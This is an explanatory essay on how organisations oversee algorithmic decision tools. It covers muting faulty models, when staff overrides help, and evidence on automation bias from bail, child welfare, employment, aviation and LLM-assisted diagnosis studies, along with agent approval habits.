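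A mute is more likely to lead to a repair if the organisation makes one person responsible for it. Nurses or case workers may be the first to see that a model is failing, but they usually can't retrain it. If no one is responsible, each group can assume that another is dealing with the fault, and people who complained have little reason to do so again once the alerts stop.

The owner should record a reason that someone can test. "Too many alerts" describes the burden but not its cause, whereas clinicians can check "COVID-19 patients are triggering false alerts" against patient records. If they find that the model also gave few useful warnings before the pandemic, waiting for the pandemic to pass won't solve the problem.

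An end date makes somebody reconsider the decision to mute a model, which matters because muting stops the complaints that would otherwise remind managers of the fault. On that date, the owner should have to restore the model, repair it, retire it or give a new reason for keeping it muted. The alerts shouldn't return automatically, since a broken model would start interrupting people again.

Finally, people who notice a fault need a way to report it to those who can repair it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report suspicious changes in a model's behaviour, that a governing committee monitor its accuracy, and that clinicians hear what the committee did. They also suggest running a model silently, without showing staff the output, before using it in a new clinical setting. A hospital could test a repaired model the same way before turning its alerts back on.

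## What happens when staff overrule individual recommendations

Unlike muting, an override rejects a single recommendation, and it helps only if staff can tell which recommendations are wrong. Findings from field studies differ widely on how often staff can do this, partly because researchers measured success differently.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for an override in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula based on facts such as a professor's age and academic field gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then expect him to stay at home, however well the formula had worked before.

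The broken leg justifies an override because the formula leaves it out and because it almost determines the outcome by itself. Few facts meet both conditions. A friend's remark that the professor looked tired at lunch is also new information, but it barely changes the odds, so someone who overrules the formula whenever a person looks tired will usually be wrong.

Staff can also easily count the same fact twice. A child welfare worker may notice four earlier reports about a family and decide that its risk score is too low, although the model has already used those reports to calculate the score. Other overrides are noise, as when a worker who has just dealt with a shocking case treats the next family more strictly than she would have the day before.

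When a model chooses between two options, staff overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose the model is correct in 800 of 1,000 cases and staff override it in 100. If they pick those cases at random, about 20 overrides will correct a mistake and 80 will create one, leaving 740 correct decisions. If 50 of the overrides are right, the total stays at 800, and if 60 are right, it rises to 820. Staff don't have to be better than the model overall, but to break even in this example they must find its mistakes two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

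The break-even point moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. If someone dismisses a flag without examining the case, the share of dismissals that must be right is

C_M ÷ (C_M + C_FA)

where C_M is again the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier fraud example, a miss cost 50 times as much as a needless review, so 98% of dismissals would have to be right. About 90% of the flags at the best threshold were false alarms. Reviewers who dismissed 100 of them at random would therefore be right about 90 times and still do harm, because they would save 90 reviews but miss ten frauds, which cost as much as 500 reviews.

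When staff instead review a company that the model did not flag, only about 2% of these overrides have to be right. With costs like these, staff can reasonably review an extra company on a hunch, but they need very good evidence to drop a flagged one.

### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

It is often hard to tell whether an override was right, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have missed a court date if released. If an employer rejects an applicant, nobody learns how well the applicant would have done the job. If child welfare hotline staff decide not to investigate a report, any abuse may go unrecorded. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

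Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 800 of the same 1,000 defendants, and they agree on 700 of them. The judge also releases 100 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and detains 100 whom it would have released. If 15 of the judge's extra 100 miss court or get arrested, the judge has done better than the algorithm only if more than 15 of the 100 detained defendants would have done the same if released. But those defendants were in jail, so the true number is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100.

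Assumptions about missing outcomes can determine a study's result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in a large American city. They first assumed that none of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested if released, and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

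Their solution relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so few outcomes were missing from their cases. The researchers extended the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released every such defendant. The estimate depends on the assumption that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, but they got similar results when they fitted the trend in several ways.

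### A child welfare hotline with faulty scores

Researchers also used a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study overrides. Call workers at the county's hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide whether to "screen in" each report, or send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The score combines estimates of how likely the authorities are to place a child outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, a mandatory flag appears, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

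The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with a long record as if it had none. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova extended their earlier study of this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, comparing the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Their data covered 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction and 10,946 from after it, excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate.

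The workers clearly used the tool. After its introduction, the share of reports they screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a mandatory flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. But they did not rely on it alone. When the fault hid a mandatory flag, they screened in the report about as often as when the flag appeared. When a score was too low, the odds of screening in the report were about 70% higher than for a report with the same true score and no error. Once investigated, these reports were also more likely to lead to services for the family or to a reopened case, so the extra attention seems to have been justified.

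The workers could see important family history that the score left out. They had the details of the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct history. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed and were used to reading those records themselves.

This is good evidence that people can catch a serious fault, but not that they can improve on a score that is working properly. Noticing that a family's history is missing is probably much easier than judging whether a model gives the right weight to a history that was included. The fault also wasn't random. Families whose scores were too low tended to be at higher risk than other families with the same true score, so workers may have responded to that risk without realising that the score was wrong.

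The outcome data are also limited. Fogliato and colleagues could see what happened after a report only if a worker had screened it in, and the decision to offer services is itself a judgement by county staff. Weak evidence from only 41 reports suggests that workers deferred to mandatory flags that should not have appeared.

Workers' discretion also produced a smaller racial gap than the scores alone would have. After the tool's introduction, workers screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of nine percentage points. If the county had screened in the same number of reports based on the scores alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Workers followed the scores to a similar degree for both groups, and the smaller gap came from other information they considered. This doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate, because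 nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated children in each group were at risk.

Fogliato and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from an earlier study, in which Bushway and colleagues examined criminal sentences in Maryland for which people had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they partly followed those that were mistakenly too low and gave more lenient sentences.

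### Screening teams and a working tool

Transcripts can show how staff explain disagreeing with a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim records of case discussions from the Department of Human Services in Douglas County, Colorado. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle.

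This is partly reasonable. A middling score means the family resembles the typical family in the system, so it gives workers little reason to change a view they formed from the report. But these may also be the closest decisions, so even weak evidence could change them.

When the workers' decisions differed from the score, they said the algorithm put too much emphasis on the past and on particular risk factors, and had no information about the context. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, so the workers don't seem to have rejected algorithms in general.

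The staff's explanations follow the form of Meehl's broken-leg example, in which a person has information that the model lacks. But staff can give such an explanation in almost every case, because a model built on past records never includes the latest conversation. Their explanations alone can't settle whether that conversation revealed something as decisive as a broken leg or only a weak cue, such as a tired face.

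Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Teams of up to four people met for an hour to discuss up to four reports. From December 2021, morning teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 with a colour from green to red. Afternoon teams could not see the score because of a technical limitation, so they provided a natural comparison.

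The tool had little overall effect on how many reports the teams screened in. The main change was that teams with the tool were less likely to screen in low-risk reports, by about 9 to 14 percentage points depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. They found no matching increase for high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often. The researchers suggest that staff may have learned from the tool or learned to ignore it, which would have opposite implications for the quality of their overrides.

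The colours themselves had modest effects. The researchers compared reports with almost identical estimated risks that fell on either side of a colour boundary. A red rather than orange rating made teams more likely to screen in a report and to choose a formal investigation. Most other boundaries made no difference, which fits the finding from Douglas County that workers respond mainly to extreme scores.

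These results are fragile. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what the main analysis would suggest. The two groups also received somewhat different kinds of report. The abstract describes comparing changes before and after the tool's introduction, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible.

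Haim and Vaithianathan also conclude that a policy based on the scores would have predicted removals from the home better than the teams' decisions did. An override can still be right, because the model excludes the current allegation by design, while the law requires the team to consider whether a child is in danger now. A low score for a family with no history doesn't justify ignoring a credible report that a parent has just injured a child.

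The most useful outcome would be one recorded whether or not the agency investigates, such as injuries reported by hospitals. Grimon and Mills (2025) used this outcome in a randomised field experiment in a similar setting, which Haim and Vaithianathan summarise. Introducing a risk tool made child protection decisions more accurate, reduced these injuries and narrowed racial and socioeconomic gaps in intervention. This is encouraging evidence for people and a model working together, but the experiment compared having the tool with not having it, so it doesn't show whether children would have been safer still if staff had overruled the tool less often.

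### Bail judges and hiring managers

Angelova and colleagues made that second comparison, between people who can overrule an algorithm and the algorithm alone. In the city they studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, so it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. From 2016 to early 2020, judges saw a score from 1 to 6 for each risk and a recommendation to release the defendant, release them with regular check-ins or detain them.

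A judge might overrule the algorithm because she prefers to release more people. Like moving a threshold, this reflects how she weighs detention against missed court dates and arrests, and doesn't mean she has misjudged anyone's risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

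At equal release rates, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime. Arrests are an imperfect measure of who commits crimes because they also depend on where the police look, but this affects the judges and the algorithm alike.

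Hiring managers may have the same difficulty. Angelova and colleagues briefly describe a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which found that managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations made worse hires. Comparing managers this way avoids having to guess how rejected applicants would have performed. But managers who overrode often may also have had weaker applicants, so the overrides may not be the only cause of the worse hires.

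The contrast with the child welfare hotline is smaller than it looks. Allegheny's workers saw scores distorted by a fault, while the judges were overruling an algorithm that was working as intended. Fogliato and colleagues examined whether the workers followed misleading scores, but did not estimate how many mistakes the workers introduced by overruling correct ones. Hotline workers could be good at catching faults and still, like most of the judges, make decisions worse when the algorithm is working properly.

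### Need and benefit at the Swedish employment service

Judging an override also requires knowing what the decision is meant to achieve. In the working paper *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied the Swedish Public Employment Service, which decides whether unemployed people should look for work on their own or join a support programme. An algorithm estimates each person's chance of finding work unaided and recommends programmes for those with the lowest chances. Case workers see the recommendation but not the score, and make the final decision after a remote meeting.

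The agency wants to help people in the greatest need, but it also wants to increase employment. These aims can conflict, as three imaginary jobseekers show:

| Jobseeker | Chance of work without the programme | Chance of work with it | Benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| C | 80% | 82% | 2 |

If there is only one place, A should get it on the basis of need, but B should get it on the basis of expected benefit. A case worker who overrules the algorithm and gives the place to B would be wrong judged by need but right judged by expected benefit, even if the algorithm had predicted everyone's chances perfectly. The two standards are certain to agree only if people with better chances always benefit less from the programme.

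Bail decisions don't have this complication, because detention prevents the most misconduct among the people most likely to commit it. It may arise in shops, though, as Fogliato and colleagues cite research on store managers who changed automated stock orders to account for costs that the software didn't include, such as handling goods in the shop.

Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 case workers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time without knowing whom they would meet, so each case worker had a similar mix of people. This let her estimate the missing outcomes much as Angelova and colleagues did. Case workers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases, and on balance they assigned more people to programmes than the algorithm recommended.

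To measure how well case workers assigned programmes by need, she looked at the people they left to search for work alone. If case workers had reserved the programmes for those who needed them most, many of these people should have found full-time work within six months. The share who did was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to search alone. About 71% of case workers did better than random assignment, but only 20% did better than the algorithm.

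The agency had already weakened the algorithm by using cutoffs that changed with the length of unemployment, which moved support towards people who had been out of work for longer. Only about 5% of case workers beat the algorithm's original ranking, compared with the 20% who beat the version in use. Part of the case workers' apparent success therefore came from being compared with a poorly adjusted tool.

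Total employment fell as the number of overrides rose. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points and earnings by about 3%. This is evidence against the idea that case workers gave up some accuracy in judging need to help people who would benefit more, because total employment should then have risen.

After 12 months, the effect on employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though earnings were still about 3% lower. People in a programme may have less time to look for work at first, and some benefits could take more than a year to appear. But Rambjer found that most of the early loss came from which people the case workers chose for programmes, and less from how many.

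A comparison of case workers also showed little sign of a trade-off. Those who were better than the algorithm at assigning by need had 43% of all their jobseekers in full-time work within six months, compared with 38% for the rest.

Some overrides made access to programmes more equal. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants and 7% of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. Case workers assigned 15% of immigrants and 13% of people born in Sweden, narrowing the gap mostly by giving more places to people born in Sweden. These overrides were linked to lower employment among people born in Sweden and had no clear effect on immigrants' employment, so whether they were an improvement depends on how much the agency values equal access for its own sake.

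### The reasons behind good and bad overrides

Swedish case workers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, a programme of coaching and help with applications. Rambjer compared outcomes for the people they sent to search alone instead. The benchmark in the next table is 55.6%, her estimate of the share of all jobseekers who would find full-time work within six months without a programme.

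| Reason for the override | Jobseekers | Share finding work, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some degree, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already receiving help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Ineligible because they sat on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
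| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

A job that starts next month is very close to a "broken-leg" cue, because it is a fact that the jobseeker can report at the meeting, it isn't among the algorithm's inputs, and it nearly settles the question. Overrides based on a general impression that someone would find work did less well, but still better than the benchmark. This suggests that Rambjer's case workers were not simply bad at prediction.

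People who declined the programme did worst, with only about 24% finding work. Judged by need, the algorithm was right to select them. But the programme would not necessarily have helped someone who didn't want to attend, and the agency told case workers to consider people's preferences. The overrides for company board members and people who already had help followed from their eligibility or circumstances, and were not really predictions. An organisation that counted all these decisions together would learn very little about its staff's judgement.

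The table is only a rough guide because the benchmark covers all jobseekers, whereas these people had been unemployed for at least several months. That would usually make their prospects worse, but the algorithm rated them above people it recommended for more intensive support.

Swedish case workers could resolve some disagreements without an override by correcting the information that the algorithm used and running it again. If a jobseeker has given the wrong occupation, correcting it is better than guessing how much the recommendation should change, because the algorithm gives the corrected fact its usual weight. This also avoids counting the fact twice. An override is still necessary when the important fact isn't one of the model's inputs.

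The bail study shows a similar difference between useful and useless information. Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who did not used the information it had in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which are poor predictors of risk.

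Dramatic events also swayed them more easily. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores. The rate of misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change. The earlier case was hard to forget, but it gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

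The obvious signs of good judgement are unreliable substitutes for such detailed analysis. Experience did not distinguish the better decision-makers in either study, and neither did pay in Sweden. The better judges were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The better Swedish case workers and the more successful hiring managers overrode the algorithm less often, but the better and worse judges overrode it at similar rates. An employer that restricted everyone with a high override rate might therefore let many poor decision-makers continue overriding the model and stop some of the few who improve on it.

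### Blame and the decision to overrule

When people decide whether to overrule a model, they also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases that could have gone either way. Her explanation is that the recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

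A judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation to release someone can point to the algorithm if things go badly, but if she releases someone against its advice, she has to defend the decision alone. She may therefore follow a harsh recommendation even when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

Public attention seems to strengthen this caution without improving decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual release decisions shortly after the election.

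## Automation bias and overrides that are never used

A judge who becomes stricter just before an election has presumably considered the recommendation and decided that following it is safer for her. But people also follow automated advice without checking it, even when the information that would reveal a mistake is on the same screen. The right to overrule a model doesn't protect against these mistakes, because people see no reason to use it.

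### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Much of the early research on this failure came from aviation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish four ways of dealing with automation. Use means choosing to switch it on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a task without considering the effects on the people who work with the system.

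Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers have balanced false alarms against misses without considering how rare the event is. They also argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Suppose a manager gives a case worker 200 recommendations to approve each day. She might approve them all unread, which is misuse, or ignore the tool and decide every case as she did before, which is disuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) also consider misuse and disuse together in *A Framework of Automation Use*.

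The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, their term for a kind of misuse in which people treat an automated cue as a substitute for looking at the evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error happens when someone overlooks a problem because the automation failed to detect it. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

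A nurse who overlooks a deteriorating patient because no sepsis alert has appeared makes an omission error. If she acts on a false alert even though the chart clearly points to another cause, she makes a commission error.

### An experiment with and without an aid

Skitka tested whether people miss more with an automated aid than without one. In her first study, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button.

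Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
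| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students working alone. (The report also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.) The aided students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although checking the map or gauges would have revealed the errors.

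The aid still improved performance overall because it helped with the other 88 events. But the total gives every event equal weight. If the six unannounced events had been engine fires, five more correct responses overall would not have made up for two more missed fires.

### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that checking takes attention, and people with several tasks have less to spare. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

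Skitka's results complicate this explanation. Students with the aid checked less, but they did not follow the moving target more accurately, as they should have if the aid had freed their attention for other work. They also found the experiment just as difficult as students without the aid did.

Staff may also leave overrides unused because a long run of correct outputs has taught them to trust the tool, which is partly reasonable if the tool is good. Suppose checking a recommendation takes five minutes. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a case worker who checks everything finds an average of one mistake per 100 minutes of work. If it is wrong in 0.5% of cases, she needs nearly 17 hours to find one. As a model improves, the same amount of checking finds fewer mistakes, even though each remaining mistake may do just as much harm.

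In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught far fewer failures when an automated monitor's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This supports the idea that steady performance makes people less watchful. But people can follow a tool without believing it is nearly perfect. In Skitka's study, students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time (the actual figure was 94%), yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

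The study is weak evidence on whether the students who trusted the aid most made the most mistakes, because the report's table and text conflict. In the table, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid failed tended to make fewer errors, as the trust explanation predicts. According to the text, the same figures show that students who thought the aid was more reliable made fewer errors.

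People may also try less hard because they feel that the tool shares their responsibility. Psychologists call a similar effect in groups social loafing. Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In her own study, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the students were asked about responsibility after the task, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

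In a second study, Skitka found that two people made no fewer mistakes than one. The second student in each pair was also responsible for monitoring the aircraft, but had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve at the same time. Shared responsibility or divided attention could explain why the extra person didn't help. An organisation that asks a busy colleague to countersign decisions may have the same problem.

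Finally, overriding a recommendation is often harder or riskier than accepting it. A case worker may accept with one click but have to write an explanation or ask a supervisor before she can override. She may also fear blame if she is wrong, as the bail judges in Albright's study apparently did. It is less clear how much the paperwork itself matters, because judges face public criticism after a serious crime, whereas a case worker may only be trying to avoid a two-minute form.

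### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

The early experiments used aids that gave short instructions. A large language model can also write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, which may make the mistake harder to notice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of this problem with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

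The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

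Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors given unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

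These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had the same advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would have been about 28 points, even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Doctors who saw a wrong recommendation may have been misled by it, but they also lacked the correct recommendation that the other group could copy. The 28-point estimate combines these two effects, so part of it may not reflect automation bias. The trial shows that doctors' answers depended on the quality of the recommendations, but it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than none.

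The trial's high error rate makes its result hard to apply to ordinary work. A doctor who finds one obvious mistake in six cases may start checking the others more carefully. If a model is wrong only once in 100 cases, she may have stopped checking by the time the error appears. Doctors could also be more careful in practice than they were in the trial, because real patients can answer further questions and real mistakes have consequences.

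### Training, accountability and other remedies

All the doctors in the 2025 trial had training, so the trial shows only that training did not eliminate automation bias. Skitka's second study compared kinds of training directly, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid as before. The researchers told some students that they *could* check the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

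Students told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Students who learned about the errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

Even after the best training, students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the methods reduced omission errors, perhaps because in those cases no instruction appeared to remind students to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's finding that one kind of training reduced part of it.

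Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights with faulty automation. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, but those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. An employer can't assume that adding a signature box will make staff feel accountable. The feeling also may not have caused the better performance, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

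Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that was not there but that they would have expected to see. Written justifications may therefore be unreliable, because a case worker who must explain why she accepted a recommendation may sincerely list evidence she never checked.

Another approach is to make people think before they can follow the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs, including one that required participants to answer before seeing the model's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing a recommendation and an explanation, but people tended to dislike the ones that helped most. A control that improves decisions can therefore make a tool less acceptable, whereas in the student forecasting studies, being able to adjust a forecast made it more acceptable.

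Explanations alone may not correct automation bias. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the recommendation is well reasoned, even though a good explanation should help them spot bad reasoning.

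Telling people where to look may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors could each consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers introduced clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These ratings came from three other language models.

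The doctors with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Because they received all the additions together, the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light helped. The traffic light seems more useful because, unlike a general figure, it indicates which recommendations to doubt. But if the other models failed to detect ChatGPT's error and produced a green light, doctors would have even less reason to check.

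### Approval habits with AI agents

AI agents can ask users for approval much more often than diagnostic tools do. A programming agent may ask for permission to read a file, edit it, run a test and edit the file again. When nearly every request is harmless, users may start approving them out of habit, or change the settings so that the agent no longer asks.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its agent for programmers. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does before the user writes again), compared with 5% for new users.

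Experienced users may have stopped approving individual actions and started watching the work as a whole, stepping in when something went wrong, so this pattern doesn't look like simple neglect. However, interruptions probably increased partly because users can refuse a bad action when the agent asks for approval, but have to interrupt the agent when it doesn't ask.

Other differences between the groups could matter too, since people who continue for hundreds of sessions probably found the agent useful and may give it harder tasks. The figures also come from the company that sells the product. Above all, they do not measure how many harmful actions users missed. Interrupting 9% of turns would be poor supervision if those turns were mostly harmless and the harmful ones went unnoticed.

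An interruption may also come too late, after the agent has sent an email or deleted a record. Automatic approval is therefore more suitable for editing a draft than for making a payment. Switching off the prompts for reversible actions may remove very little protection, especially if the user was already approving them unread.

### Rare overrides in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to assign unemployed people to one of three profiles. The software scored answers to 24 questions on topics such as age, education and willingness to work. The profile determined what help a person could receive, and people in the third profile had relatively few options.

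The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the profile if she disagreed with it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases. The usual explanations are that they had little time, worried about their supervisors' reactions and regarded the computer as objective. These match several proposed causes of automation bias, but we can't tell from the override rate which of them mattered.

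It may also understate how much influence counsellors had. They asked the questions and entered the answers, so a counsellor who expected an unsuitable profile could have interpreted a vague answer differently. The system would then have produced the profile she wanted and recorded no override.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018 because a government regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data would be used. The ruling did not establish whether counsellors had exercised independent judgement. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

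Spanish police have used a tool called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers can raise this level but not lower it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases.

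This rule makes sense if underestimating the danger is much worse than overestimating it, although raising a level unnecessarily could take protection away from another woman when police are short of staff. The rule also means that the 95% figure doesn't separate officers who agreed with the level from any who thought it was too high but had to keep it. The remaining 5% measures only how often officers raised the level. The Polish figure is not directly comparable, because that system let counsellors replace the assigned profile with another one.

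In January 2025, Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which removed the lowest of the five risk levels, so every case now receives at least a "low" rating. This corrects one kind of underestimate without relying on officers to notice it, but it doesn't help them recognise when a case rated low should be rated high.

### How social workers describe using a tool

Some public employees do not defer to scores. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 people who worked with children and families in Britain and the United States. The interviews covered three tools, one that raised flags according to written rules and two that used machine learning. Eight interviewees were using a tool at the time, and the other five described how they expected to use one.

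Snow classified 13 people by what they said about their decisions and how they responded to three imaginary cases. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, a practice she calls "artificing". Five ignored it, and only one deferred to it. Some people fitted more than one category.

The person who deferred shows why self-reports can mislead. She first said even five risk flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child she knew and had no concerns about, but to whom the tool had given five flags, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suggests this may have been caution rather than automation bias, because investigating a safe child seemed less dangerous than ignoring a child at risk. Accepting a low score despite signs of danger would have been stronger evidence of deference, but nobody did this.

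Seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own judgement still showed signs of bias. When the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, some were more cautious because they had heard that a similar child the week before had turned out to be suffering abuse. Like the bail judges, they seemed to give too much weight to a memorable case.

The interviews also suggest a link between having influence over a tool and using it. Two people who worked with the same tool knew that its data were often out of date. One felt that managers had ignored her complaints, and she ignored the tool. The other joined a trial to improve the data and was happy to keep using the tool. This fits the idea that people tolerate a flawed tool if they have some say in correcting it, but two interviews can't establish the cause. Several people who combined the tool with their own judgement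 also understood it better and saw more value in it.

Snow may have found so little deference because training discouraged it. One interviewee said staff had been told not to base a decision solely on the tool, and people who have heard this are unlikely to tell a researcher that they do. A few interviewees also worried that deference would grow as the tools became familiar, which interviews during the first year could not test.

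### Testing for automation bias

A low override rate can have causes other than automation bias. The model may be right nearly every time, or staff may already have corrected the information it uses. Staff may also have good reason to accept a recommendation they think is slightly wrong, for example because the option they prefer would lead to the same service.

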